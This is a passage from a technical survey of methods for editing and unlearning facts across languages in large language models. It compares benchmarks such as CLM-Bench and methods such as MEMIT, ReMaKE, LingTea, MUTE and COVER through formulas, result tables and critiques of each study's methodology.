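*CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) addresses the same question by comparing the final weight changes. Its benchmark starts from Chinese because translated English datasets are full of obscure foreign names and contain few people or works that matter to Chinese speakers. Such a dataset could make a model look worse at Chinese than it is.

Hu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, generate the facts rather than taking them from Chinese texts. It wrote them in Chinese with English versions, across 24 subjects such as Chinese literature and modern Chinese history. Reviewers then removed duplicates and errors, leaving 1,010 facts, each with a true answer and a false one to edit in. The English versions are therefore machine translations, though reviewed ones. The sample entry in the generation prompt is about the economy of medieval Europe,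 so some facts may not be specific to China.

The table shows how well four models produced the new answers after MEMIT edited 1,000 facts at once in Chinese, in English, or in both languages together. Each score is the percentage of answer tokens the model got right.

| Model | Chinese edits, asked in Chinese | Chinese edits, asked in English | English edits, asked in Chinese | English edits, asked in English | Both, asked in Chinese | Both, asked in English |
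|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63 | 20 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 68 | 22 | 47 | 81 | 64 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 27 | 34 | 58 | 7 | 55 |
| Llama-2-7B (Chinese version) | 13 | 30 | 40 | 71 | 14 | 70 |

Llama-3 scored 44% in Chinese after English edits, but this may not be evidence of transfer. With a related method called PMET, it scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whichever language the researchers edited in. PMET had apparently changed very little, so these may simply be the scores of an unedited model, which can get some tokens of a false answer right by chance. If so, almost nothing transferred in either direction. The scores before editing would settle this.

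The benchmark's transfer score appears to be the lower of the two languages' scores divided by the higher, so it can be high even when both scores are low. AlphaEdit's Chinese edits to Qwen2 get a transfer score of 99% because the model scored 17% in both languages.

Editing in both languages usually worked about as well in each language as editing in that language alone. For Llama-3 and Qwen2, editing in both is a workable but laborious way to keep the two languages consistent. In Mistral and the Chinese version of Llama-2, the Chinese edits damaged the models' Chinese, and the English edits did not prevent this. Chinese scores were far lower after the combined edit than after English edits alone (7% against 34% in Mistral).

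To explain the independence, Hu and colleagues compared the weight changes that MEMIT made at layer 12 of Llama-3. They flattened the changes into vectors and found cosines of 0.03 to 0.04 between the Chinese and English ones. The change from editing in both languages closely matched the sum of the two single-language changes, with a cosine above 0.97. They conclude that models store Chinese and English knowledge in separate subspaces.

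The formulas suggest a more modest reading. For a single edit in each language, the cosine between the two weight changes is a product:

$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = \cos(r_1, r_2)\,\cos(C^{-1}k_1, C^{-1}k_2).$$

Two edits would have a cosine of only 0.03 if their residuals had a cosine of 0.3, about what Verma and colleagues' averages imply for Chinese, and their keys had a cosine of 0.1. Edits can therefore look unrelated even when their residuals and keys are moderately related. Hu and colleagues also have no baseline from within one language, such as the cosine between edits for two English wordings of the same fact.

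Additivity also follows largely from the method. When $C$ is large compared with the new keys, MEMIT's update is close to $R_1K_1^\top C^{-1}$, which is a sum with one term per edit, so edits to two unrelated English facts should be just as additive.

Hu and colleagues' other measures add little. They report angles of nearly 80 degrees between the subspaces of the two changes for small batches, but each subspace uses ten directions. A single edit has only one, so the other nine are numerical noise. The same measure gives 63 degrees between the combined edit and the sum, even though the two are almost equal. The overlap between the most-changed neurons, up to about 0.3, suggests sharing. If they compared the top 5% of neurons, as they did for the combined edits, the overlap expected by chance would be about 0.03.

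### Does the geometry explain the failures?

A large gap at the edited layer matters only if it affects the answer. Verma and colleagues tested whether it does by correlating each fact's gap with its transfer penalty, which is how much more a direct edit raises the likelihood of the new answer than an English edit does. The rank correlations were 0.22 for German, 0.20 for Urdu, 0.12 for Hindi and 0.11 for Chinese. All are statistically reliable, but the gap accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in rank.

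Their theory allows for this, because although a small gap implies a small penalty, a large gap needn't imply a large one. The later layers may be insensitive to the directions in which the edit misses. The averages also match behaviour poorly. Before alignment, German has a larger gap than Hindi or Urdu, even though English edits transfer to German far better. After alignment, the gap rises in Urdu and Chinese while efficacy improves, and falls slightly in German while efficacy gets worse. The strength of arrival, $\alpha$, does rank German first.

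A deeper problem is that $r_2$ isn't the only change that would produce the Hindi answer. It is the vector that one run of gradient descent happened to find, and many others might work. Verma and colleagues provide the best test of this themselves. For 21 facts, they compared the residual for an English prompt with the residuals for other ways of putting the same fact. The orthogonal part was

- 0.72 for an English paraphrase;
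- 0.83 for English with the relation reversed ("Y is the capital of X" for "The capital of X is Y");
- 0.83 for German;
- 0.92 for Urdu, 0.94 for Hindi and 1.03 for Chinese.

Even after squaring, well over half of the mismatch with Hindi therefore appears within English alone. Yet English edits usually carry over to English paraphrases. Fang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's new answers held for 94% of rephrased prompts in Llama-3. An edit can evidently succeed without resembling the one a separate optimisation would have produced.

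Some of the mismatch is still specific to language. The orthogonal part for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese was on average 0.25 higher than for the paraphrase, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.32. But German was no worse than reversed English. Running the English optimisation twice on the same prompt from different starting points would show how much mismatch comes from the search alone, but Verma and colleagues do not report this control.

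The algebra also describes only where an edit changes the model, which may not be where the model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit at some layer doesn't show that the layer was necessary, or even the best one to change. Verma and colleagues chose layer 20 of 32 because English edits worked best there. Meng and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 XL, the states at the subject's last token mattered most for recall around layer 15 of 48, which is proportionally much earlier.

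Editing a late layer may make the model output a particular English word without changing the fact that its languages share. Fierro and colleagues found that decoder-only models determine the language of the answer before they retrieve it, so at layer 20 the model might already need a different vector for each language, even if it used a single stored fact earlier. Verma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out shared representations. The formulas also don't apply to unlearning by fine-tuning, which has no fixed $r_1$ and seems to act mainly on the last layers.

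## Editing methods designed to work in every language

To make edits carry over to other languages, researchers have trained the editor on translations, looked for neurons that languages share, repeated the edit in each language, and put the new fact in the prompt. Each method also tests an idea about what an ordinary edit lacks.

### Training an editor on translations

The oldest of these methods predates today's chat models. In *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022) worked with trained editors such as MEND. In each training step, the editor first changes the model so that input $x_e$ gets the new answer $y_e$. Training then adjusts the editor to reduce two losses, shown here without their weights:

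$$L_{\text{rel}} = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(x_e;\theta_u),\,y_e\big), \qquad L_{\text{loc}} = \text{KL}\big(f(x_r;\theta_u)\,\|\,f(x_r;\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta_u$ are the model's weights before and after the edit, and $x_r$ is an unrelated input. The first loss is low if the edited model gives the new answer, and the second is low if its predictions for $x_r$ stay the same.

Xu and colleagues changed only the languages of these inputs, drawing them at random at each training step. After an English edit, one step might check for the new answer on a Chinese translation of $x_e$ and use a French sentence as the unrelated input.

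They tested this on mLAMA, which has fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Messi plays for ___" in 53 languages, and on XNLI, a three-label task in 15 languages. The table gives percentages for English edits, averaged over all the test languages.

| Editor | Languages in editor's training | New answer, mLAMA | Unrelated answers kept, mLAMA | New label, XNLI | Unrelated labels kept, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
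| MEND | English | 25 | 61 | 85 | 95 |
| MEND | All | 100 | 76 | 98 | 98 |
| KnowledgeEditor | English | 37 | 50 | 70 | 97 |
| KnowledgeEditor | All | 65 | 53 | 86 | 95 |
| Editable Training | English | 51 | 17 | 71 | 95 |
| Editable Training | All | 100 | 24 | 89 | 93 |

Training on translations greatly improved results on mLAMA and better protected unrelated facts, but MEND still changed about a quarter of the unrelated answers.

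Xu and colleagues kept the new answer in the language of the edit because many names have no translation in the dataset. An English edit to "Paris SG" therefore counted as successful if the model filled the gap in a Chinese sentence with the English name. The near-perfect accuracy is good evidence that an editor can learn to recognise the same question in another language, but it doesn't show that the model can then produce the Chinese name, which a user would also want and which many later edits fail to achieve.

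The researchers also gave the editor a learned mask for each language, on the theory that a multilingual model uses somewhat different parameters for each. For an edit in language $l$, the mask amplifies parts of what the editor reads:

$$\text{mask}(z, m^l) = z + m^l \odot z.$$

Here $z$ is the input to a layer or the gradient at its output, $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and the entries of $m^l$ lie between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps most of them at zero. Most of the improvement clearly came from the translations, since with edits in all languages, the masks raised MEND's accuracy on mLAMA only from 95% to 96%, and KnowledgeEditor's from 47% to 56%. The masks that MEND learned on XNLI were also nearly the same for every language in most dimensions.

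Once trained, such an editor needs each new fact in only one language. But Xu and colleagues point out that parallel data for facts is hard to obtain. Their editor also makes each edit to a fresh copy of the model, so nobody knows how it would handle a long series of corrections.

### Looking for neurons that languages share

If languages store a fact in the same neurons, an edit aimed at those neurons should work in all of them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*. To change the author of *Lolita* in English and Chinese, their method, LU-LAFNs,

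- has another language model write 30 paraphrases of the question in each language;
- selects the neurons in a few chosen layers that are often active for the paraphrases in both languages;
- searches for one set of changes to those neurons that makes the model answer "Shakespeare" in each language, with a penalty like ROME's for side effects;
- stores the changes outside the model, together with the novel's title in both languages, and applies them only when a question contains one of those titles exactly.

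In Llama-3.1-8B, the method produced the exact new answer for 99% of the edited English questions and 84% of the Chinese ones. MEMIT reached 80% and 75%. Every method in this comparison received each edit in both languages, so the figures don't measure any gain over an English-only edit.

LU-LAFNs kept 100% of its answers to unrelated questions, but this follows from the matching rule, which doesn't apply edits to such questions. The questions come from ZsRE, where, for example, an edit to an illustrator's birthplace is paired with a question about the singer of a rock band. The score doesn't cover other facts about the edited subject, such as the year *Lolita* came out.

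The evidence that the selected neurons matter is weak. Averaged over all the scores, the method reached 74.9 with the selected neurons, 74.9 with every neuron in the same layers, and 74.7 with a random set of the same size. The selection included 68% of the neurons in each layer, so a random set of that size would contain about two-thirds of the selected neurons anyway. A random control would have been more informative for the strictest selections, which still worked fairly well with 5% of the neurons.

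The choice of layer made much more difference. Changes at layer 12 alone scored 73.4, while changes at the last layer alone scored 33.4. Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest that a single change so close to the output can't produce answers in different languages.

Verma and colleagues measured a mismatch between edits computed separately in two languages. The layer 12 result indicates that one change in the middle of the model can serve both English and Chinese, even if separate searches would have found quite different changes. The shared change might still combine two language-specific ones, because the search can adjust thousands of neurons at once. The method also worked with twelve languages, with an average score of 71. If unrelated answers were again all unchanged and reasoning scores again close to zero, the model must have answered roughly 90% of the edited and rephrased questions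 correctly.

*MEMLA* (2024) presents a method that edits a model's weights using an edit in one language. The method first scores how much each neuron contributes to the answer in each language. It treats neurons that score high in every language as language-independent, and the other neurons that score high in the edit's language as specific to that language. It then trains two low-rank weight updates, one restricted to each group, and adds both to the model. Finding the language-independent neurons still requires the question in every language.

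The tests used the 1.3-billion-parameter model mGPT and 12 languages. An edit counted as a success if the new answer became more likely than the old one. The method's English edits succeeded in 74% of cases in the other languages, compared with 71% for both MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning. Its Chinese edits succeeded in 66%, compared with 58% for MEMIT. MEND succeeded in only 35% of cases in English but 48% in the other languages, so about half of the cases may count as successes without any transfer.

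Removing parts of the method tests the theory more directly. Transfer from Chinese fell from 66% to 61% without the update to language-independent neurons, and also to 61% without the update to Chinese-specific neurons. If edits reached other languages mainly through the language-independent neurons, leaving out the update to those neurons should have reduced transfer far more.

The method also protected unrelated facts unevenly across languages. After Chinese edits, it averaged 10 out of 100 on unrelated facts in other languages, against 9 for MEMIT. The whole gain came from Japanese, where it scored 43 against MEMIT's 14. Over the other ten languages, it averaged 6.8, against 8.7 for MEMIT. On chained questions after Chinese edits, the method scored 83 in Chinese but only 6 in other languages.

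### Repeating the edit in each language

Engineers can also make each edit in every language instead of relying on transfer, but the edits may interfere with one another. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues made MEMIT edits to Llama-3.1-8B in both English and Chinese, the average score fell from 68 to 59 in English and from 63 to 57 in Chinese, compared with editing in one language only. In Qwen2-7B, the average score fell by only about 2 points, which is closer to what Hu and colleagues found when they combined edits in the same two languages.

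Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, address this problem for edits that arrive one batch after another. Their method, LangEdit, extends AlphaEdit by adding the keys of each finished batch to the Wikipedia sample that later edits must not disturb. It then finds the directions that none of these keys use, the columns of a matrix $U'$, and projects the next update onto them:

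$$P = U'U'^\top, \qquad \text{so that } Pk = 0 \text{ and } \Delta W\,k = 0 \text{ for every earlier key } k.$$

If an engineer has edited a fact about *Lolita* in English, a later Chinese edit should ideally add nothing at the English key. The method only approximates this because few directions are completely unused.

This is the opposite of cross-lingual transfer. The better LangEdit works, the less a Chinese correction can change the answer to an English question from an earlier batch, so an editor would have to repeat any correction to an already edited fact in every language.

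Sun and colleagues made 2,400 edits in batches of 100, across English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese, in three models. The largest gains they report over earlier methods are 2.2 percentage points in editing accuracy and 5.65 points on general tasks in several languages. They tested no low-resource languages. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) examines interference across 12 languages, with single-language MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits as the baseline.

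### Showing the model the new fact

*Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Haddow and Birch, 2023) presents ReMaKE, a method that stores new facts as questions and answers in a list and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question in any language, a separate small model compares it with every stored fact and returns the best match, or nothing if no fact is relevant. ReMaKE then puts any matching fact in the prompt, optionally after 16 worked examples.

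The researchers trained the small model on questions translated into 12 languages and tested the system in the same 12. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-2-7B gave the exact new answer after English edits. IKE has no retrieval step.

| Method | English | German | French | Turkish | Russian | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 69 | 16 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| IKE | 100 | 51 | 43 | 39 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
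| ReMaKE, no examples | 96 | 65 | 53 | 45 | 28 | 25 | 6 |
| ReMaKE, English examples | 100 | 58 | 48 | 43 | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| ReMaKE, bilingual examples | 100 | 82 | 73 | 71 | 63 | 55 | 32 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the language of the examples. Both prompts contained the same English fact and the same number of examples, but accuracy in Russian and Chinese was three times as high with bilingual examples as with English ones. Each bilingual example pairs a statement in English with the same statement in the language of the question. This probably showed the model that it should translate the name, whereas the English examples encouraged it to copy the English spelling, which an exact-match test counts as wrong.

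Retrieval also solves much of IKE's problem with unrelated questions. IKE kept its original answer to 38% of unrelated questions in English and to fewer than 6% in each other language. ReMaKE with bilingual examples kept its original answer to at least 94% in every language, because it usually retrieves nothing for an unrelated question. Reasoning from the new fact remained poor, at 31% in English and 1% to 11% in the other languages.

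These results come from only 743 facts and depend heavily on the prompt or the model. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues retrieved the fact in both English and Chinese and put both versions in the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered only 16% of edited English questions exactly, compared with 96% to 100% in the original study.

### What retrieval can reveal about storage

The prompt supplies the new fact, so retrieval would work equally well whether the model stored Nabokov's authorship once for all languages, separately in English and Hindi, or not at all. Most of the facts in these tests are false, so the model can't have stored them beforehand. A high score therefore reflects how well the model reads and translates, not whether languages share stored facts.

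Without bilingual examples, ReMaKE did much better in German than in Russian, Chinese or Thai. Many tests of weight edits show the same pattern. In ReMaKE's case, the pattern can't reflect where the model stores the new fact, because the model doesn't store it. Part of the gap between close and distant languages in editing tests may therefore arise when the model generates its answer.

In-context editing is still useful as a control. *MEMLA* treats it as an upper bound on what an edit can achieve, and its results help separate failures of the edit from failures of the model to use the new fact. After English edits to mGPT, the new answer beat the old one in 68% of cases in Russian and 62% in Thai. With the fact in the prompt, the figures were 95% and 67%. The model could clearly use the new fact in Russian, so the weakness lay in the edit. In Thai, it could barely use the fact even when the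 prompt stated it, so a failed edit there reveals very little about the editing method.

### How the families compare

*Editing Across Languages*, a survey of this field by Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025), concludes that no existing method works reliably for every language pair. The table compares the main methods on three practical questions.

| Method | Does each new fact need translating? | Does it reach languages absent from its training? | Where is the new fact? |
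|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' editor | No, but training the editor takes parallel data | Partly: MEND trained on English alone averaged 25% on mLAMA | Weights |
| LU-LAFNs | Yes: question, answer and subject | Not by design, since it matches names it has stored | External store of changes to neurons |
| *MEMLA* | The question, to find shared neurons | Untested | Weights |
| LangEdit | Yes: one edit per language | Not its aim | Weights |
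| ReMaKE | No, but training the retriever takes translations | Untested | Prompt |
| In-context editing | No, though examples in the target language help | Needs no training, but depends on the model's ability in the language | Prompt |

For the last row, Durrani and colleagues cite a benchmark on which simple in-context editing had reasonable success across 53 languages. They warn that facts in the prompt take up space, especially in languages whose words the model splits into many tokens.

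The survey rates a newer method, X-KDE, as the best overall. Its first stage trains a model on parallel data to apply an edit stated in one language to questions in another. Its second stage trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question. The survey classes X-KDE as fine-tuning, but it extends LTE, an earlier method that gives the model a description of the edit along with the question. If X-KDE works the same way, its training teaches the model how to use corrections, and each correction must still be supplied in the prompt. According to the survey, LTE also does well across languages, although its training edits were all in one language. This fits the evidence from prompting that multilingual models apply a new fact across languages much better when it is in the prompt than when it is edited into their weights.

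The ranking is tentative because the survey reports no new experiments and the studies it compares use different scores and dataset versions. Its claim that better transfer always means weaker protection of unrelated facts is also too general. Xu and colleagues improved both on mLAMA by training on translations, and ReMaKE did better than IKE on both.

Where the new fact is stored may not matter to someone who only wants current answers, but it matters a great deal if the old fact must be removed. With ReMaKE or LU-LAFNs, deleting the external store restores the old answer, Nabokov, in every language. Because LU-LAFNs requires an exact match, a misspelled title or a transliteration missing from the store would also restore the old answer for that question.

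## Unlearning methods designed to work in every language

The obvious way to remove a fact from every language is to unlearn it in all of them. In Lu and Koehn's tests with planted news stories, a forget set in both English and the story's own language removed nearly every false answer. Skow and colleagues argue that this doesn't scale to every language a model can handle, because translations of the forget set often don't exist and each new language adds to the cost. In their experiments, unlearning in all the languages also did more damage to the facts the models were meant to keep and to the text they generated in those languages.

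Hwang and colleagues found that even with a forget set in every language, some facts forgotten in one language survived in another.

Researchers have tried both to make unlearning in many languages less damaging and to get by with forget data in only a few.

### A teacher weighted by language

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, took the first approach with LingTea. It uses ordinary gradient ascent on the forget set, but has a new retain loss:

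$$\mathcal{L}_r = \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

The first term trains the model to match the predictions of a "teacher", the model before unlearning. The second is ordinary training on the retain text. The weight $\kappa$ is the average probability the teacher gives to the words of the sentence. If $\kappa$ is 0.6 for an English sentence and 0.1 for its Telugu translation, the first term gets 60% of the weight in English but only 10% in Telugu, where the teacher's predictions are poor.

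LingTea picks a language at random for each example, so training takes about as long as it would for one language. It still needs the forget set in every language.

Choi and colleagues tested it on 32 sentences in ten languages, using four models with up to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of next tokens that the largest model, BLOOM-3B, predicted correctly. The low-resource languages are Basque, Urdu, Telugu and Swahili.

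| Method | Forget set, English | Forget set, high-resource | Forget set, low-resource | Other sentences, English | Other sentences, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 35 | 27 | 37 | 27 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain training | 26 | 24 | 15 | 36 | 25 |
| LingTea | 18 | 21 | 17 | 36 | 25 |
| LingTea, one language at a time | 14 | 13 | 9 | 36 | 27 |

LingTea made the model forget more than gradient ascent did in English and the high-resource languages, but slightly less in the low-resource languages, which its weighting was supposed to help. The same happened in the other large model, XGLM-2.9B, although there LingTea did much less damage than gradient ascent to the model's predictions of other text.

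The test also had little to do with removing memorised text, because BLOOM-3B had probably not memorised the forget set. Before unlearning, it predicted those sentences no better than others. A model that had never seen them would presumably also score about 36% in English. LingTea halved that score and raised perplexity on the English forget set from 42 to about 21 million. It made the chosen sentences very unlikely in ten languages, which is different from making the model behave as if it had never read them.

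A second test used 32 facts in nine languages. BLOOM-3B's recall of the English facts fell from 50% to 20%, but XGLM-564M's only fell from 28% to 25%. Choi and colleagues also found that forgetting up to four times as many sentences was harder, and that splitting them into successive batches didn't help much. In a preliminary experiment with existing methods, unlearning in English alone didn't lower BLOOM's accuracy in other languages much. But they tested LingTea itself only in languages in the forget set, so those results don't show whether its forgetting spreads to other languages. In the later *μ²-Bench*, LingTea did well in held-out languages compared with other methods.

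### Removing a subspace of the weights

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested whether forgetting spreads from one language to others. They translated TOFU's invented authors into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and added versions of the Chinese and Hindi in Latin letters. With the English original, this gave seven variants. They then compared standard unlearning methods with their own method, UNLEARN, which

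- finds a small set of directions in the model's weights that encode the target facts;
- compares them with the directions used by unrelated tasks, to separate out what the tasks have in common;
- removes the remaining directions by projection.

If the columns of a matrix $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions to be removed, a projection changes a weight vector $w$ to

$$w' = w - BB^\top w,$$

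which has no component left in any of those directions.

The measure of success is TOFU's forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test, with anything above 0.1 counting as a pass. Lizzo and Heck describe the test as a comparison with the original model, but the original model scores almost zero, so the comparison must be with a retain-only model, as in TOFU. A badly damaged model should therefore fail, because it doesn't resemble a retain-only model. Gradient ascent did fail, with a general utility score of zero.

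In Llama 3, no standard method passed in either English or Spanish after unlearning in English, so most of the Spanish failures provide little evidence about transfer. The exception is FLAT, which trains only on the forget set. It came close to passing in English (0.08) but scored practically zero in Spanish. UNLEARN passed in both languages, scoring 0.26 in English and 0.20 in Spanish.

Some of the figures for the standard methods need checking. After unlearning in Spanish with gradient difference, Mixtral and Aya-23 have the same utility scores, 0.4914 in Spanish and 0.0439 in English, although they started from different scores.

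The next table shows UNLEARN's results on Aya-23, the most multilingual of the models. Utility combines nine measures of what the model can still do.

| Tested in | Utility before | Forget quality, unlearned in English | Utility, unlearned in English | Forget quality, unlearned in Hindi | Utility, unlearned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
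| Italian | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Hindi | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Chinese | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Chinese in Latin letters | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 | – | – |

Unlearning done in English also worked in Spanish and Italian, but it failed in Hindi and Chinese unless the text was written in Latin letters. This fits the script effect that Xiang and colleagues found, and names that keep their English spelling could explain it here too.

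The claim that UNLEARN does minimal damage holds only for some language pairs. Aya-23 lost about a third of its utility in Hindi and nearly half in Chinese after English unlearning. After Hindi unlearning, it lost about 30% of its utility in English but did not forget the facts in that language. The newer Llama 4 did somewhat better, keeping 79% of its Hindi utility after English unlearning, compared with 69% for Llama 3, though its forget quality in Hindi was still just below 0.1.

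Lizzo and Heck also unlearned in every variant except one and tested on the one left out. They report that this always worked better than unlearning in a single other language, but in Aya-23 it scored 0.17 in Spanish, below the 0.25 from unlearning in English alone. It passed in Hindi (0.20), but the forget set presumably included the same Hindi text in Latin letters, and unlearning in that alone had scored 0.18.

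The paper's most interesting experiment splits each language's directions into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder specific to that language. Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language. The abstract says this "harms all languages", but in the reported results the model's utility stayed largely intact. Removing one language's remainder caused forgetting only in that language, with a modest loss of utility.

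This is causal evidence that facts depend on something the languages share. It also suggests that the model needs the language-specific part as well to give the answer. A single stored fact with a separate output route for each language would produce this pattern. But finding the shared part requires the facts in every language, so the experiment doesn't provide a way to avoid translation.

General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation where forget quality is high and utility survives, but suppression is harder to rule out. The test compares only outputs, and a p-value above 0.1 means only that it failed to find a difference from the retain-only model. Lizzo and Heck report no attempt to recover the facts. Deleting directions from the weights might be harder to reverse than teaching the model to refuse, but testing that would require training the model further.

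### Unlearning in a single middle layer

If languages share meanings mainly in a model's middle layers, unlearning in those layers should carry over to every language. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) presents MUTE, a method based on this idea. MUTE first scores every layer in two ways.

The first score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), asks whether questions that are similar to each other in one language are also similar in another. For each language, it takes a table of the similarities between all pairs of questions, $K$ for one language and $L$ for the other, and measures how well the tables match:

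$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

HSIC is a measure of dependence between the two tables, and CKA is 1 when they match perfectly.

The second score, LRDS, measures how much a layer groups text by language. It is the average similarity of unrelated questions in the same language minus the average similarity of unrelated questions in different languages. A value near zero means that sharing a language has little effect on similarity.

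MUTE identifies layers with above-average CKA and an LRDS close to the lowest in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, these are layers 8 to 23 of 32. MUTE then unlearns by changing the weights of a single layer in that range. For RMU, the researchers use layer 9, the earliest layer where CKA peaks.

They used 203 school chemistry questions as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and fine-tuned the model on them, along with history and law questions, in all seven test languages. They then unlearned the chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese, using the history and law questions as the retain set. The table shows average accuracy in these source languages and in German, French, Hindi and Italian after RMU at different depths.

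| Layer changed | Chemistry, source languages | Chemistry, other languages | History and law, source languages | History and law, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 73% | 69% | 52% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 47% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 62% | 32% |
| 9 | 2% | 1% | 65% | 47% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| 30 | 77% | 72% | 69% | 52% |

Changing an early layer ruined performance in the other languages, and changing a late layer had almost no effect. Changing a middle layer reduced the chemistry score to almost zero in languages not used for unlearning, while the history and law scores fell only slightly. Unlearning in German, French and Italian instead gave nearly the same result.

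Depth clearly matters for RMU, but the two scores aren't a precise guide to the best layer. In Qwen-2.5-7B, choosing by these scores led to layer 19, where average chemistry accuracy was still 16%. Using layer 12, which was outside the chosen range, reduced it to about 2%, while history and law accuracy was only slightly lower (12% against 13%). The damage from changing early layers also depends on the method. In Llama, changing an early layer with SimNPO left average history and law accuracy at 55%, compared with 22% for RMU.

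The researchers also compared MUTE with gradient ascent on all layers. With the same three source languages, gradient ascent at a high learning rate cut average chemistry accuracy to 1% but left history and law at 20%, while a rate one-fifth as high left chemistry at 56%. MUTE with RMU cut chemistry to 1% and left history and law at 55%. This comparison changes the unlearning method as well as the layers, so it doesn't show how much restricting the change to one layer contributed. Running RMU or SimNPO on all layers would have been a better control.

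### Whether MUTE removes the chemistry

The very low chemistry scores are a reason for doubt. Llama answered 12% of the English questions correctly before any fine-tuning, but only 2% after MUTE at layer 9 and none after MUTE at layer 16. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. A model that scores far below both 12% and 25% has lost more than the chemistry it learned in fine-tuning. It may have stopped giving usable answers to questions that look like chemistry.

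Li and colleagues use the logit lens to argue that MUTE removes knowledge instead of suppressing it. After unlearning at layer 9, the probability of the correct English answer inside the model fell from 29% to 1.5%. But it had been 23% before the model learned these questions, so by this measure too, unlearning did more than reverse the learning. And because RMU scrambles the model's internal states, reading them should give nonsense whether or not the weights still hold the answer.

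The high history and law scores rule out a general collapse, but they don't show that the damage is limited to chemistry. The researchers didn't test subjects such as physics or biology, so the model could have learned to fail on all science questions.

The test may also make transfer easy, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is presumably the same letter in every language and only the language of the question changes. In the tests by Skow and colleagues, RMU transferred well in that case without any special choice of layer, and the removed knowledge leaked mainly when the answer changed language too. Asking the model to explain the chemistry in Hindi would be a harder test and closer to the real risk.

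The main experiments with MUTE don't test whether the unlearned chemistry knowledge can be recovered. Such a test is particularly important here because Sheshadri and colleagues used a little further training to recover much of the hazardous knowledge that ordinary RMU had hidden.

### Choosing which languages to unlearn in

Skow and colleagues keep the training method fixed and choose which languages to train in. When training is limited to three of six languages, their method, COVER, looks for the three from which unlearning should spread furthest to the others. It chooses them using harmless examples from the retain set, so nobody has to translate the forget set first.

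COVER starts by measuring how well the model matches each example in a source language $s$ with its translation in another language $t$. It compares hidden states at the last token of the prompt, averaging the similarity over all layers. The margin for example $i$ is

$$\delta_{s\to t}(i) = a_{s,t}(i,i) - \max_{j \neq i} a_{s,t}(i,j),$$

where $a_{s,t}(i,j)$ is the similarity between example $i$ in $s$ and example $j$ in $t$. A large margin means that the model represents the example as much closer to its own translation than to anything else. Averaging over the examples gives a score $M_{s\to t}$ for each pair of languages.

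A set of source languages $S$ then gets credit for the best match it offers each remaining language:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} M_{s\to t},$$

where $T$ is the set of languages outside $S$. The simple version of COVER picks the set with the highest $F$. The full version adds other summaries of the same margins, such as the worst-covered language, and learns how to weight them from 180 earlier unlearning results.

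The choice of languages makes a large difference. In a group of six that included Hausa, Nepali and Swahili, the worst set of three left about twice as much residual access in the other languages as the best. Picking the three languages that work best individually isn't reliable, perhaps because they can all affect the same languages.

The table shows the access remaining in the three omitted languages after SimNPO removed about 95% of access in the three chosen ones. The two requests, A and B, cover different sets of facts about TOFU's fictitious authors.

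| Model and request | Average over all sets of three | Best set from an earlier request | COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, A | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| Tiny Aya, B | 37% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, A | 50% | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, B | 47% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, A | 49% | 37% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, B | 50% | 42% | 42% |

COVER reduced residual access by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average choice. The smallest gain, for Llama on request A, was 3.8 points with a standard deviation of 6.9 across training runs, so it may not be a real gain. Reusing the best set from an earlier request did about as well overall, but finding that set takes many trial runs. The learned weighting added little here because it chose the same languages as the simple version for Tiny Aya and Qwen. It helped much more on one request from another dataset, where COVER cut residual access from 41% to 32% and the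 simple version cut it only to 39%.

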